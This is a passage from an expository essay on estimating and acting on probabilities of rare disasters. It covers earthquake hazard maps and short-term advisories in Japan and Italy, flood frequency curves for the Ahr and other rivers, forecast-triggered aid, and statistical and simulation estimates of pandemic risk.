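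In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) went further and called for abandoning the method. One reason, which Stark had given before, is that it turns rates into probabilities without evidence that earthquakes are random. Another is that it conflicts with how earthquakes behave. In an Italian catalogue of 20,547 earthquakes, as in many others, shocks come in clusters. A long quiet spell therefore makes a further long wait more likely, whereas on the BPT model it makes an earthquake more likely to come soon.

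The Italian pattern describes earthquakes of all sizes across whole regions, so it may not apply to the largest earthquakes on one plate boundary, such as the Nankai Trough. If it did apply there, eighty quiet years would be a reason to lower the forecast. The Nankai record looks fairly regular. None of its eight gaps is shorter than 92 years, which would have about a 0.2 percent chance of happening if nine earthquakes had come at random over the same period. Part of the regularity comes from seismologists counting the great earthquakes of 1944 and 1946 as one event, which removes a gap of two years.

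Critics of the maps also disagree with one another about the physics. Mulargia and colleagues say that observations contradict the idea that strain builds up and makes an earthquake due. Zaccagnino and Sornette criticise models with constant rates for ignoring that build-up, so a map that satisfied one group would not satisfy the other.

Mulargia and colleagues also argue that the maps fail in practice, since many disasters have struck places rated as low risk. This argument is weak as it stands, because judging the maps only by places where disasters struck repeats the forecaster's dilemma. MacGillivray calls the inference "naive falsificationism" and adds that a mismatch between a map and events may come from wrong inputs, coding errors or chance.

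A later study by Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, shows how hard it is to test a hazard map. They invented a region of about 70,000 square kilometres and made a map for it. They then simulated 10,000 shaking histories using the same earthquake rates as the map, so the map was correct by construction.

If a map shows 500-year shaking, about 10 percent of places should experience shaking above the mapped level within 50 years. Over all the simulated histories, the share did average 10 percent. But in a quiet region like north-west Europe, it ranged from almost none to about 90 percent in single histories, because one rare large earthquake can shake most of the region at once. An observer who lived through one of the bad histories would have wrongly concluded that the map was useless.

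The researchers also found that 50 years of observations in the quiet region could not show that a map understated the hazard by 93 percent or overstated it by 200 percent. In a region a hundred times more active, similar to California, the same period could reveal errors beyond roughly 20 percent too low or 30 percent too high. Vanneste and colleagues say even the second result is too optimistic, since they left out the very largest earthquakes.

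Fifty quiet years are not evidence that a hazard map works, nor is a single disaster evidence that it doesn't. Comparing many widely spaced sites, as Marzocchi did in Italy, gives a better test, but mainly for moderate shaking. Mulargia and colleagues conclude that officials should accept that safety levels are political choices and take responsibility for them, while still involving seismologists. An official who follows their advice would still have to decide whether to spend more on strengthening schools in Tokyo or in Hokkaido, and some estimate of relative hazard seems better than none for that decision.

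### The Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026

An earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, on 28 July 2026. By 1 August, officials had counted 36 deaths. Two earthquakes in April 2016, of magnitudes 6.5 and 7.3, had killed more than 270 people in the same region. The committee had already published ratings for the faults, and Kumamoto University's summary of the earthquake (2026) compares them with what happened.

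| Area | Magnitude expected | Rating before the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Hinagu section of the Hinagu fault zone | about 7.5 | S* (high) |
| Takano–Shirahata section of the same zone | about 6.8 | X (unknown) |
| Southern Kyushu as a whole | 6.8 or more | 7 to 18 percent in 30 years |

According to the Earthquake Research Committee (2026), S means a chance of at least 3 percent in thirty years. The asterisk means that the time since the last earthquake is at least 70 percent of the average gap between earthquakes. X means that too little is known about past earthquakes to estimate a probability. Seol Rae-on (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that the committee had put the Hinagu zone's thirty-year chance at up to 6 percent.

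The earthquake broke the north-eastern part of the Hinagu section and part of the Takano–Shirahata section. It is hard to say whether either section's forecast came true, because the magnitude lay between the two expected and the rupture crossed the boundary between sections that the committee had rated separately. The regional forecast is much easier to score, because it specified only an area and a minimum magnitude. An earthquake of that kind came within seven months of the date for which the committee had calculated its ratings, but one such outcome doesn't show that the forecast probability of 7 to 18 percent was too low.

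A resident could have learned from the S* rating which faults to worry about, although nobody could have learned the year of the earthquake. The Straits Times' *Unruptured fault from 2016 likely behind powerful Japan temblor* (2026) reports that experts had repeatedly pointed out that the 2016 earthquakes left the southern Hinagu zone almost unbroken. The seismologist Shinji Toda found that small shocks near the zone had more than doubled since 2016. He believes the 2016 earthquakes added strain to the part that broke in 2026.

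Another part of the rupture also fits the recurrence models badly. Geographers from Hiroshima University found signs that a short stretch near the northern end of the Hinagu zone, which had moved in 2016, very probably moved again in 2026, according to the newspaper Kobe Shimbun (2026). Faults like this usually move at intervals of a thousand years or more. On a BPT model with an average gap of a thousand years, the chance of a second earthquake after ten years is practically zero. The stretch may have moved only because its neighbour dragged it along, or the 2016 earthquake may have released only part of its strain. Either way, a model that resets the whole section to zero after each earthquake would have missed the second movement.

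The X rating, "unknown", was accurate, since geologists had not found enough traces of past earthquakes, but a resident could take it to mean that there was nothing to fear. The committee also warns that even its lowest rating does not mean an area is safe, because an active fault is itself a sign that large earthquakes are possible.

### When the chance rises for a week

Long-term probabilities can't tell a mayor to do anything this week. Short-term ones might, if they ever get high enough to justify an evacuation.

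Small earthquakes shook L'Aquila for months before the magnitude 6.3 earthquake of 6 April 2009. They raised the chance of a large one, but it stayed well under 1 percent a day. In 2010, the seismologists Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi asked whether these odds could have justified evacuating the town. Following the cost-loss rule, they weighed the probabilities and expected deaths against the cost of moving people, and concluded that evacuation would rarely be worthwhile. They recommended concentrating on the most vulnerable buildings instead.

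The same earthquake forecast can justify leaving a weak building but not evacuating a whole town. Suppose the chance of a large earthquake is 0.1 percent a day. The 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in and around a town of about 70,000, or roughly 0.4 percent. At that death rate, each resident's risk of dying is about four in a million a day. If a life is valued at 3 million euros, removing that risk is worth about 13 euros a day per person, which would not cover a bed elsewhere, let alone lost work. For people in a building so weak that an earthquake would kill one occupant in twenty, removing the risk is worth 150 euros a day each, which could well cover a hotel room.

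This result does not mean that the officials handled the crisis well. A probability too low to justify evacuation may still be high enough to justify telling people which buildings are dangerous and what to do if the ground shakes. The tremors went on for months, so the officials had time to do this.

Japan now has alerts for this middle range. On 8 August 2024, an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck at the western end of the Nankai Trough, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first "megaquake advisory". Officials put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the following week at roughly 0.5 percent, several times the usual 0.1 percent. They asked people to carry on with daily life, check their emergency supplies and agree on evacuation routes. Some trains slowed down, a few towns closed their beaches and hotels lost bookings. No great earthquake struck that week, and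 the advisory ended.

The 0.5 percent is better grounded than the thirty-year figures because it comes from counting how often a magnitude 7 or so earthquake anywhere in the world has been followed within a week by a much larger one nearby. The "usual" figure is less certain because it depends on the disputed long-term forecast. A thirty-year chance of 80 percent is equivalent to 0.1 percent a week, and 20 percent to 0.014 percent. The chance during that week was about the same on both models, but it was about five times the usual figure on one and about 35 times on the other.

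On 8 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori in northern Japan, the agency issued a similar advisory for the coast from Hokkaido to Chiba. Officials estimated the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week at about 1 percent. Japan had created this alert because a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off the same coast two days before the Tohoku disaster of 2011, and nobody told the public to be ready for a larger one. Officials again asked people to keep working but be ready to flee at once, and again no great earthquake followed.

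The probabilities in both advisories fall between the invented thresholds used earlier, 0.2 percent for putting emergency services on alert and 2 percent for evacuation, so they justified readiness but not evacuation. Japan has a stronger alert for the Nankai Trough. If a magnitude 8 earthquake breaks only part of the trough, officials ask people who could not escape a tsunami in time to evacuate for a week, because the chance that the rest will break is then much higher.

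After the Kumamoto earthquake of 2026, the committee told people to expect further shaking of similar strength for about a week, especially for the first two or three days, and gave no probability. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2026) reported shocks of magnitude 6.1 and 5.8 by the next evening, but no shock as large as the first had occurred by 9 August.

If the estimates of 0.5 and 1 percent were right, there was a 98.5 percent chance that both advisories would pass without a great earthquake. At 0.5 percent each, it would take about 140 advisories to have an even chance of at least one great earthquake, and an impatient public would stop listening long before then.

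## Floods: long records, changing rivers and forecasts that trigger action

Rivers flood far more often than great faults break, and many have gauges that have measured their flow for decades. Hydrologists use these measurements for two kinds of forecast. One estimates how large a flood a dyke, a bridge or a map should allow for over a lifetime. The other estimates whether a river will pass a set level in the next few days. Hydrologists can check the short-term forecasts against gauge readings within a few seasons, but the long-term ones are mostly about floods that no gauge on the river has measured.

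### Estimating a flood nobody has measured

A structure's design flood is the flood it must withstand, often the 100-year flood. To estimate it, an engineer takes the highest flow of each year and ranks them. In a 74-year record, the usual formula gives the largest peak a yearly chance of about 1 in 75, so ranking alone can't show how large a rarer flood would be. The engineer therefore fits a smooth curve to the peaks and extends it to rarer floods.

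A common choice is the generalized extreme value distribution, which has three adjustable numbers: a typical peak *μ*, a spread *σ* and a shape *ξ*. For rare floods, the return period of a flow *x* is roughly

*T* ≈ [1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(1/*ξ*)

The shape matters most for extreme floods. As floods get larger, their probability falls quickly towards zero if the shape is close to zero, but much more slowly if it is well above zero, which gives the curve a "heavy tail". Merz (2022) reports that flood records often have heavy tails but that it is very hard to predict how heavy a river's tail will be.

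### The Ahr valley

In July 2021, up to 150 millimetres of rain fell within 18 hours on parts of the valley of the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany. The flood killed 134 people there. It destroyed the gauge at Altenahr before the river crested, so hydrologists had to reconstruct the peak flow. Their estimates range from 750 to 1,100 cubic metres a second, according to *It could have been much worse* (Vorogushyn, Han and colleagues, 2025).

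Before that, the gauge's highest reading was 236 cubic metres a second, in June 2016. The local yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler gives the official 100-year flood at the time as 241 (*Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804*, 2023). Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues (2023) explain in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* that the official estimate left out the great floods of 1804 and 1910 because continuous measurements began only in 1946.

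In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (2022), Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues fitted the curve twice, first to the gauge record from 1946 to 2019 and then with five older floods added. Other researchers had estimated the sizes of those floods from old river profiles and high-water marks on buildings. The five-year figures below are calculated from the published results.

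| | Gauge record only | With five older floods |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year flood (m³/s) | 118 | 117 |
| 100-year flood (m³/s) | 227 | 315 |
| 1,000-year flood (m³/s) | 322 | 609 |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years |

The two curves have nearly the same typical peak and spread, but the shape parameter, which controls how quickly larger floods become rarer, is 0.06 in the first and 0.26 in the second. For the 1,090 cubic metres a second that Vorogushyn and colleagues assumed for the 2021 flood, the first curve gives a return period of about 150 million years and the second about 8,500. The five-year flood is almost identical on both, because the gauge had measured many floods of that size.

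Adding only the five old floods to the list would have left out the floods in the years between them, which nobody wrote down. So the researchers filled each missing year with a measured peak, drawn at random from those too small for people to have recorded. They repeated this 10,000 times, also varying the sizes of the five old floods, since the estimate for 1804, for example, runs from 850 to 1,440. The resulting 90 percent range for the 2021 flood's return period is 2,600 to 58,700 years. If that flood's true peak was only 750, the middle estimate falls to about 2,100 years.

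Even a simple count of past floods would have cast doubt on the first curve. On that curve, the river exceeds 286 cubic metres a second once in 419 years on average, but it did so in 1804, 1910 and 2021. If the curve were right, the chance of three or more such floods in 218 years would be about 1.6 percent. Counting the 2021 flood is a little unfair because it prompted the study, but even without it, the chance of two or more is only about 10 percent.

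The second curve also fits the largest floods badly, and those of 1804 and 1910 lie outside its 90 percent range. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the record mixes two kinds of flood. Most yearly peaks came in winter, but the largest floods, in 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021, all came in summer. A curve dominated by ordinary winter floods may understate the chance of a summer disaster. The Arkansas River at Pueblo, Colorado, has a similar problem. According to *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021), snowmelt causes most peaks there below about the 11-year flood, and rainstorms cause most of the larger ones.

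Mud from the Ahr's floodplain extends the record further. According to Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026), it holds traces of the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 and of another in the late fifth century. The 1910 flood reached only about 500 cubic metres a second, so these deposits help to date floods of roughly that size or more:

- The gauge-only curve implies one in about 37,000 years.
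- The curve with older floods implies one in about 500 years.
- The sediments imply one in 375 years or less, since some floods may have left no trace.
- The written record since 1804 implies one in about 73 years.

The gauge-only curve is clearly wrong, but the other three estimates differ by a factor of seven, depending on the reference class. The state has since raised its official 100-year flood to 500 cubic metres a second, which is closest to the last of the three.

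Officials use these estimates to draw maps that guide building and evacuation. The "extreme" flood on the Ahr map was only 1.26 times the 100-year flood. The map showed little danger to the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, the home town of 69 of the 134 people who died. Vorogushyn and colleagues recommend basing such maps on a 1,000-year flood and also marking the area that the largest documented flood covered. The second proposal is better, because the outline of the 1804 flood is useful whatever its return period. It still has limits, because in 2021 debris clogged bridges and the water rose more than two metres above the 1804 marks. The 2025 study found that if the rain had fallen 15 to 25 kilometres further east, the peak at Altenahr would have been about 32 percent higher.

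### Klemeš's objection

The hydrologist Vít Klemeš, whose complaint about past frequencies Stark quotes, would not have been surprised by a return period of 100 million years. In *Probability of extreme hydrometeorological events* (1993), he argued that a flood probability depends on four assumptions:

1. The gauge record is a short piece of a very long one.
2. The river and its climate do not change over that long record. Hydrologists call this stationarity.
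3. The river's real history is one of infinitely many possible histories, all equally likely.
4. The share of years with a flood in the one real history equals the share of histories with a flood in any given year. This is called ergodicity.

The third assumption is that the Earth's development is an experiment that could be repeated. Engineers then extend the fitted curve from frequencies of about one in ten to probabilities of one in 10,000 and beyond. Klemeš concluded that a flood probability is a "rationale" and not science, because nobody can verify or refute it. He accepted the use of a rationale where science offers no guidance, provided people recognised it as one.

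His earlier paper, *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts*, uses a perfectly regular wave to make the same point as Stark's alternating heads and tails, that a frequency need not be a probability. To treat past frequencies as present probabilities, a hydrologist has to ignore the order in which the floods came, as de Finetti's exchangeability requires. De Finetti treated exchangeability as a judgment that a person may make or refuse, while Klemeš thought hydrologists made it automatically and discarded most of what they could learn from a river's history.

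He also pointed out that a longer record should give better estimates but makes stationarity harder to believe. The past 20 years may resemble next year, but a 20,000-year record would reach back into an ice age, when some rivers did not exist. A curve can also be extended beyond any physical limit. Klemeš imagined extending one to the million-year flood on a river on Manitoulin Island in Lake Huron, under conditions in which the whole island might disappear. He thought people would generally make worse decisions with wrong probabilities than with only a qualitative idea of the danger and an admission that nobody can estimate the odds.

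His alternative was to combine the physical causes of extreme rain. For a lake in British Columbia, he took 40 years of yearly rainfall maxima and split each into three factors: the moisture in the air, how efficiently the storm system turned it into rain, and how efficiently the mountains did. Combining the 40 values of each factor could give up to 64,000 outcomes instead of 40. He adjusted for the mountains being less efficient when the air held the most moisture. He aimed only for the right order of magnitude, and admitted that the result would still be a rationale.

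What happened on the Ahr supports much of this. Klemeš had warned that a process absent from a short record could cause a far bigger flood than the usual process does, such as a hurricane straying into a region where snowmelt causes most floods. But he also recommended using only the recent period in which conditions had been roughly constant. Officials on the Ahr did this, which left out the large floods of 1804 and 1910. Including those floods would have been better than relying on a record with no large floods, even though conditions had changed slightly since then.

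### Whether past frequencies still apply

In 2008, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues challenged the second of these assumptions in *Stationarity is dead*. They defined stationarity as the idea that natural systems vary within an unchanging range, and argued that because of climate change, water planners should no longer assume it by default. At the time, the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure designed to last decades.

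Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) replied in *Stationarity is undead* that a model whose flood probabilities change over time requires hydrologists to estimate more numbers from the same few large floods. They re-examined three published American cases and found that the added uncertainty can cancel any gain in accuracy. They would use a changing model only when a well-understood mechanism drives the change, and otherwise keep a constant one with margins wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that longer records often show local trends that later reverse, so extending a recent trend can mislead.

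Ludwig and colleagues simulated the 2021 Ahr storm in a climate 2°C warmer and got 18 percent more rain and a 39 percent higher flood peak at Altenahr. Adding the five old floods to the record also raised the estimated 100-year flood by 39 percent. If all large floods grew as much as the 2021 one, ignoring climate change would lead to about as large an error as ignoring the archives. For the very rarest floods, the choice of record matters far more.

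The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Air can hold about 7 percent more moisture for each degree Celsius of warming, which is the kind of mechanism Serinaldi and Kilsby ask for. This makes the case for changing estimates stronger for rainfall than for river floods, which also depend on soil, dams and land use. Even for rainfall, the size of the change is uncertain. Studies of the 2021 storm estimated that warming had made a day of rain that heavy between 1.2 and 9 times as likely.

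Official methods have been slow to change. NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, publishes the rainfall probabilities that American engineers use to design drains and culverts. Its current standard, Atlas 14, assumes that these probabilities do not change over time. Its replacement, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption. As of early 2026, NOAA planned to publish Atlas 15 for the lower 48 states that year and for the rest of the country in 2027.

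NOAA's public page described two volumes, one for the present climate and one with projections to 2100. Smith (2025) had said in NOAA slides that the full release would include only the first. ASFPM, the association of American floodplain managers, reported that the government paused the contracts for about a month in 2025 and then confirmed both volumes. In May 2026, NOAA was still preparing an Atlas 14 update for several East Coast states, according to its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026). In Britain, *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding* notes that official estimates of extreme rain, river flow and storm surge all assume stationarity, and that only estimates of average sea level routinely allow for change.

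### Forecasts for the next few days

Short-term flood forecasting avoids most of this dispute. Forecasters feed many slightly different weather forecasts into a model of the river and calculate the share of runs in which the river passes a set level. Leonard Smith's objection that such shares describe only the model is weaker here, because people can check these shares against real floods and correct them.

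The set levels usually come from return periods, so even these forecasts depend on a fitted curve. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) follows the European flood-warning system in using levels from the 1.5-year to the 500-year flood, and gives the 2-year flood as a typical alert level. Levels that low lie well within the measured record. On the Ahr, the warning level for a 5-year flood would have been almost the same on either curve.

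In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google published in *Nature* one of the largest tests of flood forecasts, using 5,680 river gauges. They hid each test gauge's data from their machine-learning model to imitate unmeasured rivers. Their score combined the share of floods the model caught with the share of its warnings that came true. The model's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as, or better than, the same-day estimates of the leading global system, GloFAS. Its accuracy on 5-year floods was similar to or better than that of GloFAS on 1-year floods.

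This test measured hits and false alarms, not the calibration of probabilities, but data from a network of that size can be used to check both. In an average year, 5,680 gauges should record about 1,100 floods above the 5-year level. One storm can raise dozens of rivers at once, so these aren't 1,100 independent cases, but a few years of records would still show whether a forecaster was badly calibrated. The gauges should record only five or six 1,000-year floods a year, and nobody knows for certain which floods those are.

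### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

A short-term forecast can still fail when people hear only one number. In the winter of 1997, heavy snow lay over the Red River basin in North Dakota and Minnesota. The US National Weather Service forecast a spring crest at Grand Forks of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with average amounts. The city raised its defences to a few feet above the higher figure. In April the river crested at just over 54 feet, forcing more than 50,000 people from their homes and causing billions of dollars in damage.

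The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. later found that some officials had read the 49 feet as an exact figure and others as a maximum. Publishing two figures probably encouraged the second reading, because 49 looked like the top of a range. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver reports that the service's past errors implied a margin of about nine feet either way, and that it left the margin out of its forecast for fear of losing the public's confidence. He says the defences were 51 feet high and estimates their chance of failing at about 35 percent.

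That 35 percent is easy to reproduce. If 90 percent of past errors were within nine feet either way, the standard deviation is about 5.5 feet, and the chance of a crest more than two feet above the forecast is 36 percent. Another foot of dyke would have cut this to 29 percent. If a breach would cost a billion dollars, the extra foot would have cut the expected loss by about $65 million, provided that crews could build it in time. Nobody could make this calculation from the single forecast of 49 feet, and a dyke two feet higher looked safe.

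The forecast was poor but not absurd, since its margin of error implied about an 18 percent chance of a crest of 54 feet or more. The Weather Service now publishes the chance that the river will reach each of a range of levels.

### Paying people before the flood

The strongest case for letting a numerical forecast trigger action comes from aid payments. In 2020 the United Nations had an agreed plan for floods on the Jamuna, the main channel of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh, with two triggers. The first, which put the agencies on standby, was a forecast, up to 15 days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge would pass its 5-year level for three days. The second was a forecast by Bangladesh's own flood centre, up to five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Both triggers were met in July, and the UN's emergency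 fund provided about 5 million dollars.

The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about 53 dollars, by mobile phone to some 23,000 households. The economists Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst compared recipients with similar households that did not get the money. During the flood, recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly terms.

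Nobody assigned the payments at random, so part of the difference may reflect which households the programme could reach. The comparison was also between households that received cash and households that did not, so it gives good evidence that the money helped but weaker evidence that the forecast did. The same money a month later might have helped nearly as much. Testing whether the timing mattered requires paying one group before a flood and another after it. The International Rescue Committee did this in north-east Nigeria in 2022 and reported that households paid early took more precautions before the flood.

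Cash is well suited to a forecast trigger because it keeps much of its value to a family even if no flood comes. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to a family after a flood, 1.5 if it arrives beforehand and 0.5 if no flood comes, while a dollar kept back will be worth 1 in the next disaster. Paying early is better when 1.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 50 percent. If the money is worth 0.8 to a poor family even without a flood, the threshold falls to 29 percent. An unnecessary evacuation brings people no such benefit, so the same forecast would justify it less easily.

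The trigger probability still has to be checked against past forecasts, but twenty years of forecasts for a single gauge cover only about four 5-year floods. That is too few to show whether floods on the Jamuna occur about half the time when the forecast probability is 50 percent, so agencies have to rely partly on how the forecasting system performs on other rivers.

Triggers can also fail when a disaster happens. In 2016, Malawi had drought insurance with African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays out when a model estimates that enough people are affected. Millions of people needed food, but the model's estimate was far lower, so no payment was due. The model assumed a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. After a review, the insurer paid about 8 million dollars, months later than an automatic payment would have arrived. The model was estimating the effects of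 a drought that had already happened, so even a trigger that uses no forecast needs someone with the authority to overrule it.

### Warnings in Texas

The floods in the Texas Hill Country on 4 July 2025 show the opposite failure, because warnings were issued but not acted on. More than 130 people died, most of them along the Guadalupe River in Kerr County. The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon and a flash flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m. It declared a flash flood emergency at about 4 a.m. Near Hunt, the river rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes.

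The watch mentioned up to seven inches of rain at isolated spots, but some received more than ten. The first warning still came almost three hours before the emergency, but many people along the river slept through it or never received it. The county had no flood sirens. It had discussed them for years but failed to fund them. Its emergency coordinator told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep during the first hours.

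A more precise probability would have done little for people who received no warning. The county could not use the forecast it had without sirens and a rule naming who must wake the camps when a warning arrives. Both would have been worth having at any credible estimate of the river's flood risk.

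## Pandemics: few precedents and a choice between prediction and surveillance

A hydrologist with a short record can use data from neighbouring rivers, but a pandemic spreads over the whole world, so epidemiologists have only one record, and it contains few events. Since 1900, two respiratory pandemics, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, have each killed more than five million people. HIV/AIDS has killed more than 40 million, but over four decades. To estimate a yearly probability, researchers either add hundreds of older and smaller epidemics to the count or simulate pandemics on a computer.

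### A curve through four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, took the first route. They listed 476 epidemics since 1600 but estimated severity from only the 395 up to 1945, because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later ones. They knew the death toll for 182 of the 395. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and they had only dates for the remaining 105.

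They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning deaths per year for every thousand people in the world. The 1918 influenza scored 5.7. COVID-19 scored 0.33, since it was killing about 2.5 million people a year when they wrote. The share of epidemics more intense than a level *i* follows the curve

0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics with an intensity above 0.001, the lowest the curve covers. The 1.40 is the shape parameter, which sets how heavy the tail is, as in a flood curve. The shape parameter for the Ahr was 0.26 even after hydrologists had added the old floods, so the tail for epidemics is far heavier.

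On this curve, about 2.6 percent of epidemics reach the intensity of COVID-19. The chance of such an epidemic in any one year also depends on how many epidemics start that year, rising from about 2.6 percent with one to about 8 percent with three. Because the yearly number of epidemics had varied ninefold, Marani and colleagues estimated today's risk from the counts for 2000 to 2019 instead of assuming a constant rate.

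Marani and colleagues estimated one event like COVID-19 every 59 years, or a 1.7 percent chance each year. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* rounded this to two percent and added that someone born in 2000 had about a 38 percent chance of living through such a pandemic by now. In Marani and colleagues' paper, 38 percent is the chance of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 during a 100-year life. They thought COVID-19 might have been that intense without distancing and quarantine.

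The journal then published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), which changes the 59 years to 129, or 0.8 percent a year. That is far outside the original margin of 55 to 64 years, which allowed for errors of up to half in the recorded size of each past epidemic but couldn't allow for an error in the analysis itself. The 38 percent fell to 17 percent, although the summary box at the front of the corrected paper still gives the old number.

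### A hundred thousand versions of next year

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), a working paper for the Center for Global Development, instead uses simulations of influenza and coronavirus pandemics. Each simulation starts with one infected person in a country drawn from a map of likely starting places. The virus has an infectiousness and deadliness drawn from ranges based on past outbreaks. It then spreads through commuting and air travel, better-prepared governments respond sooner, and vaccines arrive after some months or not at all. The team simulated 100,000 versions of the next year and calculated the share in which deaths exceeded each of a range of levels.

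One estimate puts the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year. COVID-19 had 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022. The table converts each estimate to a 25-year chance, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, original | Intensity of COVID-19 | 1.7 percent | 35 percent |
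| Marani and colleagues, corrected | Intensity of COVID-19 | 0.8 percent | 18 percent |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | Eight times that intensity | 0.2 percent | 5 percent |
| Madhav and colleagues | Deaths from COVID-19 | 2–3 percent | 40–53 percent |

The third row may be the fairest comparison with the past, because the epidemics used to estimate the curve mostly ran their course without modern countermeasures, while COVID-19 reached 0.33 despite them.

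Neither team predicts how often new viruses will spill over from animals to people. Marani and colleagues use the recent rate of epidemics and add that if it tripled, the chance of an extreme epidemic would roughly triple too. Madhav and colleagues hold the risk at today's level, although they think spillover is increasing. They also leave out new kinds of vaccine and better surveillance, which would lower the risk.

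REPPARE, a research project at the University of Leeds, disputes the upward trend. Its *When models and reality clash* (2024) argues that laboratories now detect small outbreaks that doctors fifty years ago could not have told apart from ordinary illness. Uneven detection could also make the historical method overstate the risk. If old chronicles recorded mainly the large epidemics, the curve exaggerates how severe a typical epidemic is, and multiplying it by a fuller modern count exaggerates the risk.

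REPPARE's other main objection is that medicine has improved since 1918. Most deaths in that pandemic probably came from bacterial pneumonia that followed the influenza, and antibiotics now treat that. The objection is stronger against Marani and colleagues, whose severity data stop in 1945, than against Madhav and colleagues, whose simulation includes vaccines. But that simulation also spreads deaths fairly evenly over adults, a pattern closer to 1918 than to COVID-19.

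REPPARE adds that nothing on the scale of the largest simulated pandemics has happened in recorded history. This point is weaker, since the Ahr gauge had no record of a great flood either.

The last century's record can't settle whether the yearly probability of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 is closer to 0.8 percent or 2.5 percent. Between 1920 and 2022 there was only one, COVID-19. The chance of exactly one in that period is 36 percent under the lower estimate and about 20 percent under the higher, so the record favours the lower estimate by less than two to one. Starting the count in 1918 adds a second pandemic, and the record then favours the higher estimate by about 1.7 to one.

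The difference between the estimates can change a decision. REPPARE reports that the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of preparing properly at about $31.1 billion a year. Suppose a pandemic like COVID-19 would cost the world $10 trillion and the preparations would prevent a fifth of that loss, or $2 trillion. Counting only pandemics of that size, the action threshold is $31.1 billion divided by $2 trillion, or about 1.6 percent a year. The spending is worthwhile at 2 to 3 percent, barely worthwhile at the uncorrected 1.7 percent, and a waste at 0.8 percent. If the preparations would prevent half of the loss, the threshold drops to 0.6 percent, and both teams' estimates for a pandemic like COVID-19 support the spending.

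### Fat tails

Half of the events that Madhav and colleagues simulated averaged 120 deaths each. Only 1.4 percent killed more than 50 million people, but those events accounted for 68 percent of all the deaths. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when a few extreme cases dominate the total.

In the curve from Marani and colleagues, a severe epidemic that is ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about twice as many deaths to the long-run average as the one before, and only the size of the world's population limits the total. Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. If their model overstates the frequency of pandemics with more than 50 million deaths by a factor of two, the true average is about 1.65 million.

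Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that forecasting such a quantity with a single number is a mistake. With tails this fat, the average doesn't settle down as cases accumulate, as averages usually do. Even a milder fat-tailed distribution, in which a fifth of the cases hold four-fifths of the total, needs about 10¹⁴ observations for its average to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Cirillo and Taleb had only 72 pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths. The shape of the tail is easier to estimate, and random selections of 30 of the 72 gave similar shapes.

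Their second argument is about growth. Suppose an epidemic starts with one case and is equally likely to double every three days or every four. After 60 days it will have produced about 1,050,000 cases if it doubles every three days and about 33,000 if it doubles every four, an average of about 540,000. A forecaster who used the average growth rate would predict only about 185,000. Uncertainty about how fast a disease spreads therefore raises the expected number of cases, and an honest forecaster who ignores it will predict too few cases on average.

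Taleb and colleagues accept that people can forecast whether a fat-tailed quantity will pass a given level, but they think such forecasts are nearly useless for managing risk because they leave out how far past that level the quantity may go. Their argument therefore weakens the average of 2.5 million deaths much more than the 2 to 3 percent probability. It also undermines the $10 trillion figure in the calculation above, since the next pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 could cause a loss many times larger.

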